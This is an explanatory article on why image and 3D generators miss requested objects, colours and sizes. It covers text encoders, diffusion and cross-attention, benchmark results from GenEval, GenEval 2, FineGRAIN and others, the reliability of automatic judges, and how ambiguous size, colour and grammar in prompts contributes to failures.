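# Why image and 3D generators miss the objects, colours and sizes that users ask for

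## What does it mean for a generated image or object to miss the request?

Text-to-image generators make a picture from a description, and related systems make 3D objects. The description, or prompt, is usually a typed sentence, though many systems also accept speech, sketches, photographs or a mixture of these. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) reports that the company's image models alone make more than 3 billion pictures a week. A picture can look convincing and still not match the request because an object is missing, a colour is on the wrong thing, or the proportions are wrong.

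The prompt "a small teal suitcase beside a large orange hat" contains seven atoms, meaning elements that a viewer can check separately: two objects, two colours, two sizes and one spatial relation. The table lists the main ways the objects, colours and sizes can go wrong.

| Failure | What the picture shows |
|---|---|
| Object omission | A small teal suitcase and no hat |
| Object replacement | An orange cushion where the hat should be, or a single object that is half hat and half suitcase |
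| Colour swap | An orange suitcase beside a teal hat |
| Colour leakage | A teal suitcase beside a teal hat, or a teal wall behind both |
| Wrong shade | A suitcase in turquoise or navy, near teal but not teal |
| Reversed sizes | A large suitcase beside a small hat |
| Implausible sizes | A hat as wide as a car |

Researchers classify these errors differently. *CoBind* (2026) lists swaps separately from leakage, where one colour appears on several objects at once. *Draw and Tell* (2026) counts as leakage any picture in which one object has the colour requested for the other, so a swap is leakage in both directions. Among the rejected pictures from that paper's control version of Stable Diffusion 3.5, 12 lacked an object, 13 had a leaked colour and 22 had some other wrong colour. For another generator, FLUX.2 klein, the counts were 16, 17 and 14. These counts come only from pairs in which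 an automatic scorer accepted one picture and rejected the other, so they don't show how often either model fails.

Colour errors are fairly easy to measure. In *Color Bind*, Chai, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked for a hot-pink suitcase and a tomato-coloured hat and got a tomato-coloured suitcase. They measured each shade's distance from the requested colour in CIELAB, a colour space built to match human vision, and counted anything closer than 10 units as correct.

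Size is harder to judge from a picture, because a small hat near the camera and a large hat far away can cover the same number of pixels. Tilting an object also changes its outline. In *PhyScale*, Li, Wu and Gong (2026) describe how their correction system made a cone 2.13 times larger but also moved it 1.91 times farther away, so the cone grew by only 12% in the picture. Any judgement about relative scale therefore has to allow for distance first. Allowing for distance shows that generators tend to draw small things too large and large things too small, a pattern that Li, Whitton and colleagues (2026) call mean regression in *GenScale*.

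### What the user said and what the user meant

An implausibly big hat can count as an error even when the prompt gives no measurements for it. In one task of the *GenScale* benchmark, Li and colleagues requested familiar objects without giving dimensions, and treated a size relation as implausible if it was off by more than about 20%. That standard is based on what the user presumably meant but didn't say. In another task, the prompt stated a product's dimensions, so the picture could be checked against what the user said.

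Anyone who reads a prompt can infer some of the details it leaves out. *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (2026) gives a usable test for such details: the prompt does not name the detail, a picture drawn from the literal words would lack it, and the intended outcome contradicts nothing in the prompt. For example, "An ice cube after an hour on a sunny windowsill" passes the test because the picture should show a puddle, which the prompt doesn't mention.

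Only the user can supply the details that the request leaves out, such as whether the suitcase is leather or plastic, open or shut. *Adaptive Prompt Elicitation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) models the user's intent as a complete set of values, one for each visual feature, and notes that many such sets fit the same underspecified request. A picture can therefore get all seven atoms right and still not show the suitcase the user had in mind.

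The two standards sometimes conflict. *FineGRAIN* (2025), a catalogue of failure modes, includes a prompt for a miniature red sheep driving a white car. A generator that gave the sheep its natural size would be wrong. Even "a large orange hat" is ambiguous. A wide sun hat somewhat smaller than the suitcase is right if "large" means large for a hat, but wrong if it means larger than the suitcase. It seems sensible to let explicit words override ordinary expectations. Li and colleagues build *PhyScale* this way, with typical object sizes as defaults that a user's own figure can replace. But explicit words need interpreting too. *Presence Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) deals with "figurative vehicle intrusion", errors such as producing an actual mountain for "a mountain of paperwork".

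### From intention to words to numbers

Detail is first lost when the user turns a mental picture into nine words, before any image model runs. If the user speaks them, a speech recogniser also has to transcribe them correctly. The system can then ask about missing details or fill them in. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) has a language model do both. The model first checks whether anything that could matter to the user is still unclear. It later writes a description of 100 to 180 words that must keep every stated detail and fills in the rest with the most likely choices.

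Systems commonly fill the gaps in a request without asking the user. *Lens* (2026), a report on an image model from Microsoft, calls prompt rewriting by a language model standard practice in modern systems. Rewriting makes a request more like the captions the generator learned from. The captions Microsoft used to train Lens average about 109 words, so a nine-word request looks very different from them. But rewriting can also introduce errors. The language model may describe the most likely suitcase rather than the one the user wants, and a careless rewrite can turn "teal" into "blue-green".

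Next, the text encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each into a list of numbers. The generator receives only these numbers. If the numbers for "teal" do not reflect its connection to "suitcase", the generator may put the colour on the wrong object unless it recovers the pairing some other way.

Older systems such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 relied on CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts so that an image and its matching text get similar numbers. *oboro* (2025) describes CLIP as strong on concepts and weak on complex compositions. This may be because matching a caption to its picture seldom requires knowing which colour goes with which object; recognising that the picture contains a hat, a suitcase, some teal and some orange is usually enough. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 added T5, a Google encoder trained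 only on text, which handles phrases such as "a red cube on top of a blue sphere" better. T5 is also much bigger. *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) gives about 4.7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers inside the network) for the T5 version it tested, against 354 million for its CLIP encoder.

Many recent systems replace both with a large language model, or with a vision-language model, which also takes images as input. The *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) gives three reasons for using a vision-language model: it already relates words to visual content, keeps most of its language ability, and lets users include images in their requests. Lens instead uses GPT-OSS, a language model with 20 billion parameters.

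A stronger language model does not automatically help. In the *Comprehensive Study*, language models did worse than T5 when the generator used only their last layer's output. *GRAN-TED* (2025) reports that averaging the outputs of all layers, after putting them on a common scale, works better, and *Lens* combines outputs from four different depths. These encoders have not solved the problem, however. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that accepts prompts of up to about a thousand tokens, but still reports that current models often omit concepts when prompts involve several entities and spatial constraints.

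### From noise to picture

Most image generators are diffusion models. During training, developers add random noise to real pictures and have a neural network learn to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at each step. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe the process as coarse-to-fine: rough structure comes first and detail later. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, made it much cheaper by running it on a compressed version of the picture. Their network learns by minimising

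$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, \tau_\theta(y)) \rVert^2\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the noise actually added, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction of it, $z_t$ is the compressed picture at noise level $t$, $\tau_\theta(y)$ is the encoded prompt $y$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many training examples. The formula measures error over the whole picture and has no separate term for details such as the number of hats, so a small object in the wrong colour may add very little to the error. Many newer models, including Lens, use a closely related method called flow matching, in which the network predicts the direction of travel between noise and picture.

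The seed is the number that fixes the starting noise. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) observe in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* that two seeds produce drastically different pictures from the same prompt. Some sampling methods add no randomness after the starting noise. With those methods, the starting noise determines the whole path to the picture once the prompt is fixed, according to *Training-Free Sketch-Guided Diffusion with Latent Optimization* (2024). The suitcase and hat may therefore come out right with one seed and wrong with the next, so a single picture is weak evidence about a model.

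The prompt steers each step through an operation called cross-attention, which Rombach and colleagues write as

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The queries, $Q$, hold one list of numbers for each region of the image being generated. The keys, $K$, and the values, $V$, each hold one list for each token of the prompt. Multiplying $Q$ by $K^T$ (the keys with rows and columns exchanged) gives a score for how well each region matches each token. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of a query or key list, stops long lists from producing extreme scores. Softmax converts each region's scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the region receives the average of the values under those weights.

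Suppose, leaving aside the other words, that a region where the hat is forming scores 2 for "hat", 1 for "orange" and 0 for "teal". The weights come to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The region draws mostly on "hat", but also a little on "teal", because no term in the formula ties "teal" to the suitcase. This is one way a colour ends up on the wrong object.

The weights for a single word, laid out over the picture, form an attention map. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) warns against reading these maps as exact object outlines, but they show roughly when and where a word takes effect. Hertz and colleagues found that the early steps already set the composition. *D-Fusion* (2025) places this slightly later, reporting that the maps locate objects precisely only in the middle steps and highlight details such as a cat's face after that. In both accounts, layout comes before detail,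 so the late steps can do little to add a missing hat. When an object is missing from the finished picture, its map has no clearly highlighted area.

Developers can also strengthen the prompt's influence at every step, a technique known as guidance. *CoBind* lists over-guidance as a separate failure, in which the picture meets the constraints but the objects look deformed or the background gets worse.

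In the classic design, the encoded prompt stays the same throughout while the network uses it to generate the image. Newer architectures such as Lens and Qwen-Image-2.0 process text and image together in the same stack of network blocks. Each block of Lens updates the text features along with the image features, so the representation of "teal" can change as the image takes shape.

Other systems generate images inside a multimodal model, one that handles both text and pictures. OpenAI (2025) contrasts its earlier DALL·E, a diffusion model, with the image generation in GPT-4o, which is autoregressive, meaning that it produces the image piece by piece, with each piece depending on the earlier ones, much as a language model writes text. The network that interprets the conversation therefore also makes the picture, without a separate encoder to pass the request along. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images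 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that reasons about a basic prompt and can search the web while making the picture. *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) describes a widely used hybrid that predicts text token by token but makes images by diffusion or flow matching, so the starting noise still affects the image.

In models that work on a compressed picture, a decoder expands the result into pixels. Qwen-Image-2.0 compresses each side 16-fold, so a picture 1,024 pixels wide becomes a grid 64 cells wide. A hat 32 pixels across then spans only two cells, and its fine detail or exact shade may be lost. A 3D object needs more steps, since the system must supply sides that no single picture shows. *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* (Han, Mubarak and colleagues, 2026) treats compression,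 generation and evaluation as separate points of failure. Even when compression works well, the generator can draw something the prompt didn't ask for, and an automatic evaluator can fail to detect the error. For example, it might score a turquoise suitcase as correct when the prompt asked for teal.

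## How often do current models miss, and how is it measured?

### Simple prompts

Checking pictures by hand is slow and expensive, so most published error rates come from software that grades them. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) introduced a grader that many papers on new image models still use. Its 553 prompts follow six short templates: one object, two different objects, two to four objects of the same kind, one object in a given colour, two objects in a given position, and two objects in different colours. A typical two-colour prompt is "a photo of a green bus and a purple microwave".

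An object detector called Mask2Former looks for the requested objects and draws a box around each one it finds. The detector learned from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs labelled with 80 kinds of object, and the prompts use only those 80 kinds. The software counts the boxes to check a number and compares their centres to check a position. To check a colour, it crops the picture to the object's box, replaces the background with grey, and uses CLIP to find the best-fitting caption from a list with entries such as "a photo of a green bus" and "a photo of a purple bus". The picture passes only if everything in the prompt is right, and a model's final score is its average pass rate over the six templates. The colour test is coarse because it uses only eleven basic colours. Navy and sky blue should both pass as blue, and no prompt mentions teal.

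In 2023, the software agreed with human annotators on 83% of 1,200 pictures, nearly as often as the annotators agreed with one another (88%). The best model at the time, IF-XL, scored 61% overall, and no model scored above 35% on the two-colour prompts.

*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, December 2025) repeated the comparison with eight models released since 2022, using over 23,000 human judgements, three for each picture. The software scored the oldest model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, at 44.8%, and people scored it at 42.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got 75.4% from the software and 93.1% from people, a gap of 17.7 points. With longer, more detailed versions of the same prompts, Gemini's human score rose to 96.7%, and three other recent models (FLUX.1 dev, Bagel and Qwen-Image) reached about 95%. So current models have largely solved prompts this simple, although GenEval's own scores don't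 show this.

A gap this large between the software's scores and human grades can reverse a ranking. On the original prompts, GenEval's software scored Bagel at 78.8% and Gemini at 75.4%, while human graders gave Bagel 87.7% and Gemini 93.1%. The mismatch probably arises partly because the detector learned from photographs of ordinary scenes, such as those in COCO, where toothbrushes tend to appear in bathrooms and in people's hands. When Bagel correctly drew a toothbrush above a bus, the detector labelled the toothbrush a bird.

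*EPIC* (Mun, Cho and Ok, 2026) found the same problem in newer pictures. It had GPT-5.5 recheck 227 pictures that GenEval's software had failed. GPT-5.5, which also makes mistakes, judged 190 (84%) correct, including 75 of the 90 that had failed on two-colour prompts. The pictures came from the paper's own system, which checks and repairs a generator's output, so they may be better than a generator's first attempts. The recheck also left out every picture that had passed, so the 84% is not the share of good pictures that GenEval fails.

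### Prompts with more to get right

Kamath and colleagues also built a harder test, GenEval 2. It has 800 prompts, 100 for each length from 3 to 10 atoms. Numbers from two upwards count as atoms but "a" and "and" do not, so "three pink pigs" has three atoms. The templates combine 40 objects with 18 colours, materials and patterns, numbers up to seven, and nine relations such as "behind" and "chasing". Most combinations are random, which produces requests like a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo.

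Human annotators checked the pictures for half of these prompts atom by atom. Qwen-Image did best when it received rewritten prompts, getting 85.3% of atoms right, but only 35.8% of its pictures had every atom right. The table gives human-judged success rates in percent.

| Model | Objects | Colours, materials, patterns | Numbers | Positions | Whole prompt, original wording | Whole prompt, rewritten |
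|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 99.0 | 91.4 | 70.1 | 70.2 | 31.0 | 32.3 |
| Qwen-Image | 99.1 | 85.6 | 70.3 | 60.2 | 26.8 | 35.8 |
| Bagel | 92.9 | 75.9 | 55.6 | 50.6 | 16.0 | 22.3 |
| FLUX.1 dev | 88.4 | 68.3 | 55.6 | 37.0 | 15.3 | 29.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 91.6 | 70.3 | 52.2 | 39.5 | 14.3 | 19.0 |

The two best models almost never leave out an object, but they get the number or position of objects wrong much more often. Their error rates for colours, materials and patterns are in between, and many of those errors involve giving a property to the wrong object.

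For the last column, GPT-4o expanded each prompt to as many as 110 words before generation, but the annotators still graded the pictures against the original wording. The expanded prompts nearly doubled FLUX.1 dev's success rate and barely changed Gemini's. Gemini may already do some of this interpretation, but the experiment can't show whether it does.

It may seem odd that a model can get 85.3% of atoms right and only 35.8% of prompts. Both figures belong to the same model in the same condition, Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts, and simple multiplication explains most of the difference. Suppose each atom comes out right with probability 0.853, whatever happens to the others. A prompt with $n$ atoms then comes out entirely right with probability $0.853^n$, which is 62% for three atoms, 33% for seven and 20% for ten. GenEval 2 has equally many prompts of each length, so the expected average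 is

$$\frac{1}{8}\sum_{n=3}^{10} 0.853^n \approx 0.38$$

That 38% is close to the 35.8% that the annotators found.

The calculation assumes that every atom is equally easy and that success on one doesn't affect another, but neither is quite true. The table shows that objects are far easier than numbers. Errors also come in groups. For example, if the hat is missing, its colour and position are missing too. Because several mistakes then land on the same picture, more pictures are entirely right than the formula predicts. But longer prompts may also make each atom harder, which would leave fewer pictures entirely right.

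The results by length suggest that the second effect is stronger on long prompts. With the original wording, Qwen-Image got 82.0% of atoms right, so the formula predicts 55% success on three-atom prompts and 14% on ten-atom prompts. The annotators found 58% and 2%. Each observed rate comes from only about 50 pictures, so the 2% is a single picture, but Gemini shows the same pattern, with 58% success at three atoms and 4% at ten, compared with predictions of 60% and 18%. Assuming independence is therefore a decent approximation for short prompts but overestimates success on long ones.

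The earlier request for a small teal suitcase beside a large orange hat has seven atoms. At 85.3% accuracy per atom, a model would get all seven right about one time in three. Even at 90% per atom, it would get a ten-atom prompt entirely right only 35% of the time. To get nine in ten of those prompts right, it would need about 99% per atom.

### Colour, size and number

GenEval 2 prompts don't specify sizes, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether the hat would be larger than the suitcase. *Imag-Eval* (Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque, 2026) includes relative size, and 14 people graded pictures from six models for it. The table shows results, in percent, for five of the models on prompts that combined every skill in the benchmark: number, position, size, colour, emotion and lettering.

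| Model | Colour | Relative size | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 96 | 85 | 70 |
| Z-Image Turbo | 98 | 84 | 55 |
| FLUX.1 dev | 88 | 62 | 56 |
| DALL·E 3 | 69 | 70 | 42 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 16 | 15 | 17 |

The two strongest models make few colour errors, get relative size wrong about one time in six, and are weakest on the number of objects. This order matters more than the exact figures, because each picture came from a single seed and annotators could see from the file names which model had made it. The colour score is not the share of requested objects that appear in the right colour, because some objects may not appear at all and the scoring tries to avoid counting one mistake twice.

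The size test is also lenient because it checks only which of two objects is larger. One of the paper's example rules requires an apple to be smaller than a table, which any competent generator would draw without being told. *GenScale* is much stricter because it measures how far sizes are off.

Accuracy also falls less for colour than for counting as prompts include more objects. It fell by 19% for colour and by 71% for counting between the easy prompts, with at most two objects, and the hard ones, with up to five. Hard prompts also tend to be longer, so Mohamed Serouis and Jaramillo Duque used a regression to separate the effect of length from that of the number of objects and requirements. Accuracy on colour, size and counting fell as objects and requirements increased. After accounting for this, prompt length had no clear effect on any of the three.

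*FineGRAIN* gives a similar order for five older models. Each of its prompts targets one kind of failure, and a person judged whether the picture showed it. Four of the five models put colours on the right objects in 93% to 97% of pictures, while Stable Diffusion XL did so in 40%. On prompts about scale, the best model, FLUX.1 dev, succeeded 43% of the time. On prompts with several exact numbers, all five models scored zero. With 25 to 30 prompts per category, one picture moves a score by three or four points, which is too little to explain differences this large.

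The same model can get very different scores on what sounds like the same skill, so a score means little without the prompts used to measure it. FLUX.1 dev got 56% of the numbers right in GenEval 2 but none of the counting prompts right in *FineGRAIN*. This is probably because a typical *FineGRAIN* prompt, such as one for exactly two red apples and three yellow bananas, fails if either number is wrong. On colour, FLUX.1 dev scored higher in *FineGRAIN*, with 93% on colour binding compared with 68% on colours, materials and patterns in GenEval 2.

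### Can a model grade the pictures?

The results so far mostly come from people. Scores for the newest models mostly come from vision-language judges, which are models that look at a picture and answer questions about it. One popular method, VQAScore, gives the judge the whole prompt, asks whether the picture shows it, and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. Kamath and colleagues instead propose Soft-TIFA, which uses a separate question for each atom. If $p_i$ is the probability that the judge assigns to the correct answer for atom $i$, the two versions of the score are

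$$\text{AM} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \qquad\qquad \text{GM} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\right)^{1/n}$$

AM, the arithmetic mean, estimates the share of atoms that are right. GM, the geometric mean, is meant to reflect whether the whole prompt is right, because one very low probability drags it down. Kamath and colleagues give the example of a prompt for four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows. For FLUX.1 dev's image, the judge gave the two numbers probabilities near zero and the other five atoms 0.99 each. The AM is 0.71 and the GM is 0.01.

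Given one picture that people accepted and one that they rejected, Soft-TIFA GM scores the accepted one higher 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore. Soft-TIFA also seems to stay accurate for longer, as it lost less accuracy than VQAScore on image models newer than the judge.

GM is the geometric mean of the judge's probabilities for each atom, not the percentage of correct pictures, though papers often report it as "prompt-level accuracy". Suppose the judge gives one wrong atom a probability of 0.01 and every other atom 0.99. GM is then 0.21 for a prompt with three atoms and 0.63 for one with ten, although a person would fail both pictures. This helps explain why GM is higher than the human scores. On the same benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 44.6 by GM and 31.0 with human judges, while Qwen-Image scored 33.8 and 26.8. The arithmetic mean (AM) is much closer to human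 judgement, at 82.8 for Gemini against a human figure of 84.4.

Judges are also more accurate on some subjects than others. On relations such as "chasing" or "jumping over", Soft-TIFA's judge gave recent models an average of 31%, while people gave them 65%. *FineGRAIN* tested judges on prompts that some models got right and others got wrong. VQAScore agreed with people on 57.7% of the resulting pictures, not far above the 50% expected by chance, although it reached 84% on colour binding. *FineGRAIN*'s own judge, which answers specific questions about the picture, reached 67.4%. Judges were also more likely to approve a picture when given the prompt, which is a reason to ask "How many dogs are there?" rather than "Are there three dogs?"

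Automatic scores still have some use. A large difference between two models scored by the same judge is probably real, especially for objects and colours. A difference of two or three points is weak evidence, and a comparison of scores from different judges is even weaker.

### The newest models

On GenEval 2, the best of the newer open-weight models (models anyone can download) scores almost as high as Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the best closed model in the December 2025 audit, which had a Soft-TIFA GM of 44.6. Mun and colleagues report 42.1 for FLUX.2 dev, twice the 21.1 that FLUX.1 dev got in the audit, and 34.2 for the smaller FLUX.2 klein 9B. Like other models, FLUX.2 dev does better on colours, materials and patterns (about 95%) than on numbers (66%). Its GM falls from 73 on three-atom prompts to 18 on ten-atom prompts. Mun and colleagues also ran FLUX.2 klein with five different seeds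 on 240 of the prompts to measure how much scores vary by chance, and found a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

*UniEvo-VL* (Wu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of about 33 for Qwen-Image-2512, roughly the same as the original Qwen-Image. The later Qwen-Image-2.1 scored only 13.3. A short round of extra training on feedback about its own pictures raised that to 40.4, so the low starting score may reflect how the model responds to short, unrewritten prompts more than what it can draw.

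The strongest closed models do well when partial credit counts. In *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts*, Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad (2026) tested four commercial systems in August 2026 on 48 prompts, which a language model picked as the hardest of about 7,000 descriptions of real photographs. The three researchers work at Perle, which makes none of the systems. Gemini 3 Pro Image (Nano Banana Pro) scored 84.8 out of 100, FLUX.2 82.3, Ideogram 3.0 65.7 and Hunyuan 3.0 63.3.

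Those scores are weighted points for meeting requirements, minus penalties for errors such as garbled text or malformed objects, so they are not percentages of correct pictures. The two leaders each missed about half a requirement per picture on average, most often a number, while Ideogram often left out a requested element. The gap of roughly 17 points between the second and third systems looks meaningful, but the 2.5-point gap between the first and second does not, because each system made one picture per prompt and the scoring model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, comes from the same family as the winner. Abdoli and colleagues also did not check the scores against human graders.

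The same winning model, Nano Banana Pro, scores 23.9 out of 100 on a stricter test. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, October 2026) contains 801 prompts designed to be as hard as possible, such as one for 23 dice whose top faces add up to 131. A picture that fails an easy question, such as whether there are many dice, gets zero. For most of the hard questions, software first marks the evidence on the picture, for example by drawing a box around each die, and ordinary code then does the counting. The score of 23.9 gives credit only to pictures that meet every hard requirement, and with partial credit the model scores 40.0.

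This method should count objects more reliably than asking a judge for a number. However, the software drops any task in which it can't locate the objects, so different models are scored on slightly different sets of prompts. Hu and colleagues also chose the prompts for their difficulty, so the 23.9 figure reflects where the best models fail, not how often they fail on ordinary requests.

On these prompts, scores for OpenAI's image models rose from 5.2 for GPT-Image-1 to 6.0 for GPT-Image-1.5, 10.2 for GPT-Image-2 and 14.9 for GPT-Image-2.5. Hu and colleagues also had GPT-6 Astra, a language model, write a web page that draws the scene in code. It scored 40.5 overall, and 40.8 on prompts about quantities and precise measurements, where Nano Banana Pro scored 17.1. The results looked less attractive, but code can specify an exact count, such as 23 dice, which an image model has to learn to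 produce.

Rewriting the prompts with GPT-5.6 Sol raised GPT-Image-2.5's score from 14.9 to 33.0, which is higher than any image model scored without rewriting. Most of the gain came from prompts that involve text or a calculation, which a language model can work out in advance, such as which numbers the dice should show. But the strict score on spatial and 3D prompts fell from 18.4 to 12.5. Rewriting with PromptEnhancer-32B made almost no difference overall, so the benefit depends heavily on which model rewrites the prompts.

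## How much of the gap lies in the words of the request?

Ordinary requests leave many visual details open, so even a perfect generator would sometimes draw something the user didn't have in mind. A human illustrator asked for "a large orange hat" would also have to guess how large to make it and which shade to use.

### Size words

"Large", "big" and "small" are gradable adjectives, which means that they apply in degrees and have no fixed cut-off. A large mouse is smaller than a small elephant because we compare each animal with others of its kind. Linguists call that group the comparison class. Put simply, an object $x$ counts as big when

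$$\text{size}(x) > \theta(C)$$

where $C$ is the comparison class and $\theta(C)$ is the threshold for that class. The words rarely state either one. Pezzelle and Fernández (2019), in *Is the Red Square Big?*, tested whether models could learn to judge an object "big" or "small" from the scene around it. The best models learned the rule but did worse as the tasks became more complex, and they didn't form a general idea of "big" that they could combine with other words. These were older models that judged pictures instead of making them, so the results say little about current generators.

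"A big cup" has at least three readings:

| Reading | What the picture should show | Clearer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Large for a cup | A half-litre mug, still smaller than the teapot beside it | "a half-litre mug" |
| Large in the frame | An ordinary cup close to the camera | "a close-up of a cup" |
| Larger than its neighbour | A cup bigger than the teapot | "a cup bigger than the teapot" |

A user who types "make the cup smaller" doesn't specify whether the cup itself should shrink or move farther from the camera. Researchers who need one of these readings have to spell it out. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses separate editing instructions for an object's size and its distance from the camera. Two of them ask for a "much smaller" subject, but one specifies an object only a few centimetres in size, with the camera unchanged, and the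 other specifies a more distant object.

Test designers sometimes avoid the problem by leaving out size words. For one of the tests in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) removed ambiguous attributes such as "large" from the prompts by hand.

### Colour words, and the colours people leave out

A colour name covers a range of shades with fuzzy edges, and the range shifts with the situation. *Colors in Context* (Monroe, Hawkins and colleagues, 2017) studied this with an online game. Two players saw the same three colour patches, and one described a target patch so that the other could click on it. The analysis covered 53,365 messages from 948 games. Listeners chose correctly 97% of the time when the three colours were clearly different, 90% when one of the other colours was similar to the target, and 83% when all three were similar. Speakers also used more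 words when the colours were more similar, averaging 3.3 words per message in the hardest condition and 1.7 in the easiest.

People resolve some of the vagueness by considering what else the speaker could have said. In a simplified example from Monroe and colleagues, "blue" fits patches A and B, "teal" fits only B, and "dull" fits A and C. A listener who takes "blue" literally gives A and B a 50% chance each. But a speaker who meant B would probably have said "teal". Suppose speakers choose each word in proportion to how likely a literal listener is to pick the right patch after hearing it. They then say "blue" half the time for A and a third of the time for B, so the chance that "blue" means A is

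$$\frac{1/2}{1/2 + 1/3} = 0.6$$

A typed prompt helps less because the user and the generator have no shared set of colour patches to choose from. A colour code would remove the vagueness if the generator could follow it.

Speakers also tend to leave out colours that everyone expects, which linguists call reporting bias. Kamath and colleagues note that "yellow banana" is a less common phrase than "green banana", because bananas are usually yellow. *Is BERT Blind?* (2023) found the same bias in image captions by counting pairs of colour words and nouns in 2.33 billion captions from the web. Captions leave out whole objects as well. *A Survey of Current Datasets for Vision and Language Research* (2015) reports that, for 500 densely labelled photographs, each caption mentioned an average of 2.7 of the roughly 8 main objects.

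The bias seems to harm counting and position more than colour. Kamath and colleagues estimate that only 1.7% of captions in LAION, a collection of captioned web images, give a count that matches something visible, and only 0.1% describe a spatial relation. The word "black" alone appears in 3.2%. They also argue that models can learn colours from other objects, because black shoes and a black horse are about the same colour. They tested models that interpret images, but generators that learn from similar captions probably face the same shortage. More data of the same kind wouldn't fix the shortage, but asking annotators for more detail helps. Some sets of instructions produced two to three times as many counts and spatial relations for the same photographs.

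### Words with two meanings

"Bat" can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and early generators sometimes drew both. In *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) tested 17 prompts containing words with more than one meaning on OpenAI's DALL·E 2, generating 12 pictures for each. Both meanings appeared in 80.3% of all the pictures, and in 11 of the 12 for "a bat is flying over a baseball stadium". Changing "bat" to "fruit bat" in a similar prompt produced only the animal.

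*Schrödinger's Bat* (2022) suggests that a diffusion model can draw both meanings of an ambiguous word like "bat" because the text encoder represents the word roughly as the sum of its meanings. A translation program has to output one French word for "bat", but nothing requires a diffusion model to settle on one meaning.

Double meanings were much rarer in a larger, more recent test. *Un-Doubling Diffusion* (Kaskov, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) used 171 ambiguous words, generated 50 pictures per word with each of 11 newer models, and had people label all 94,050. About 5% showed more than one meaning. The drop from 80% to 5% isn't a fair measure of progress, because Rassin and colleagues wrote most of their prompts to bring out both meanings, while Kaskov and colleagues used each word on its own. Only two of the 17 words in the earlier test, "bass" and "date", produced both meanings without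 any context.

Drawing the wrong meaning of an ambiguous word may be a bigger problem than drawing both meanings, especially when a system translates the prompt first. The Russian word for a romantic meeting becomes "date" in English, which can also mean the fruit. Kaskov and colleagues tested 37 such meanings on the model Playground 2.5, and half the pictures showed a meaning the user hadn't asked for. When a language model expanded the Russian prompt before translation, the share fell to 22%. Both rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because every word in the test became ambiguous in translation.

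Expansion works here because the Russian word has only one meaning. If the whole prompt is "bat", a language model can only guess which meaning the user wants, so the picture may show only one meaning but the wrong one. The user can resolve the ambiguity by stating the meaning. In *Follow the Flow* (2025), the system replaced the ambiguous word's encoding with a clean encoding of the meaning the user specified, and 95% of the pictures matched that meaning.

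### Unclear grammar

The prompt "a red car and house" leaves it unclear whether the house should be red. Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Elephant Flying?*, collected 1,200 ambiguous prompts, including 127 in which a word may apply to one or both of the things joined by "and" or "or", such as "The girl looks at the red butterfly and bird". A grader who assumes that only the car should be red will count a red house as a colour leakage error, even though the picture fits a reasonable reading of the prompt.

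Another 74 prompts in the collection have a phrase that could belong to either of two things. In "the boy looks at the girl with a telescope", either child could have the telescope. Yamaki, Mochihashi and colleagues (2026), in *CCG Diffusion*, used these prompts to test Stable Diffusion and Sana, a newer model that uses a language model as its text encoder. From the same sentence and starting noise, a generator draws the same picture whichever reading the user intends. Yamaki and colleagues compared the original sentences with two ways of making the intention clear, using five seeds per reading. The table gives the percentage of pictures that matched the intended reading, as judged by GPT-6 Astra.

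| What the generator received | Stable Diffusion | Sana |
|---|---|---|
| The ambiguous prompt | 63.0 | 64.1 |
| The prompt plus a sentence stating the intended reading | 70.0 | 70.9 |
| A reworded prompt, with cross-attention also steered towards the intended reading | 75.3 | 82.7 |

A second judge gave lower scores but ranked the three conditions in the same order. A picture that fits exactly one of two readings would score 50% on average, so the 63% and 64% scores probably include some pictures that fit both, such as one where both children have telescopes.

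The reworded prompts allow only one reading. For example, "It is the girl with a telescope that the boy looks at" replaces the original when the girl should have the telescope. On Sana, this rewording accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Removing it lowered the match rate by 18 points, while removing the steering lowered it by 0.9 points, which could be chance. So for these prompts, unclear wording explains about half of Sana's failures, and most of the rest come from the generator or from mistakes by the judge. On Stable Diffusion, removing the rewording lowered the match rate by only 4.1 points, which could also be chance. Its CLIP encoder represents word order poorly, so a clearer sentence may give the generator much the same input. The share of failures caused by unclear wording could be quite different for everyday requests, because researchers chose all 74 prompts for their ambiguity.

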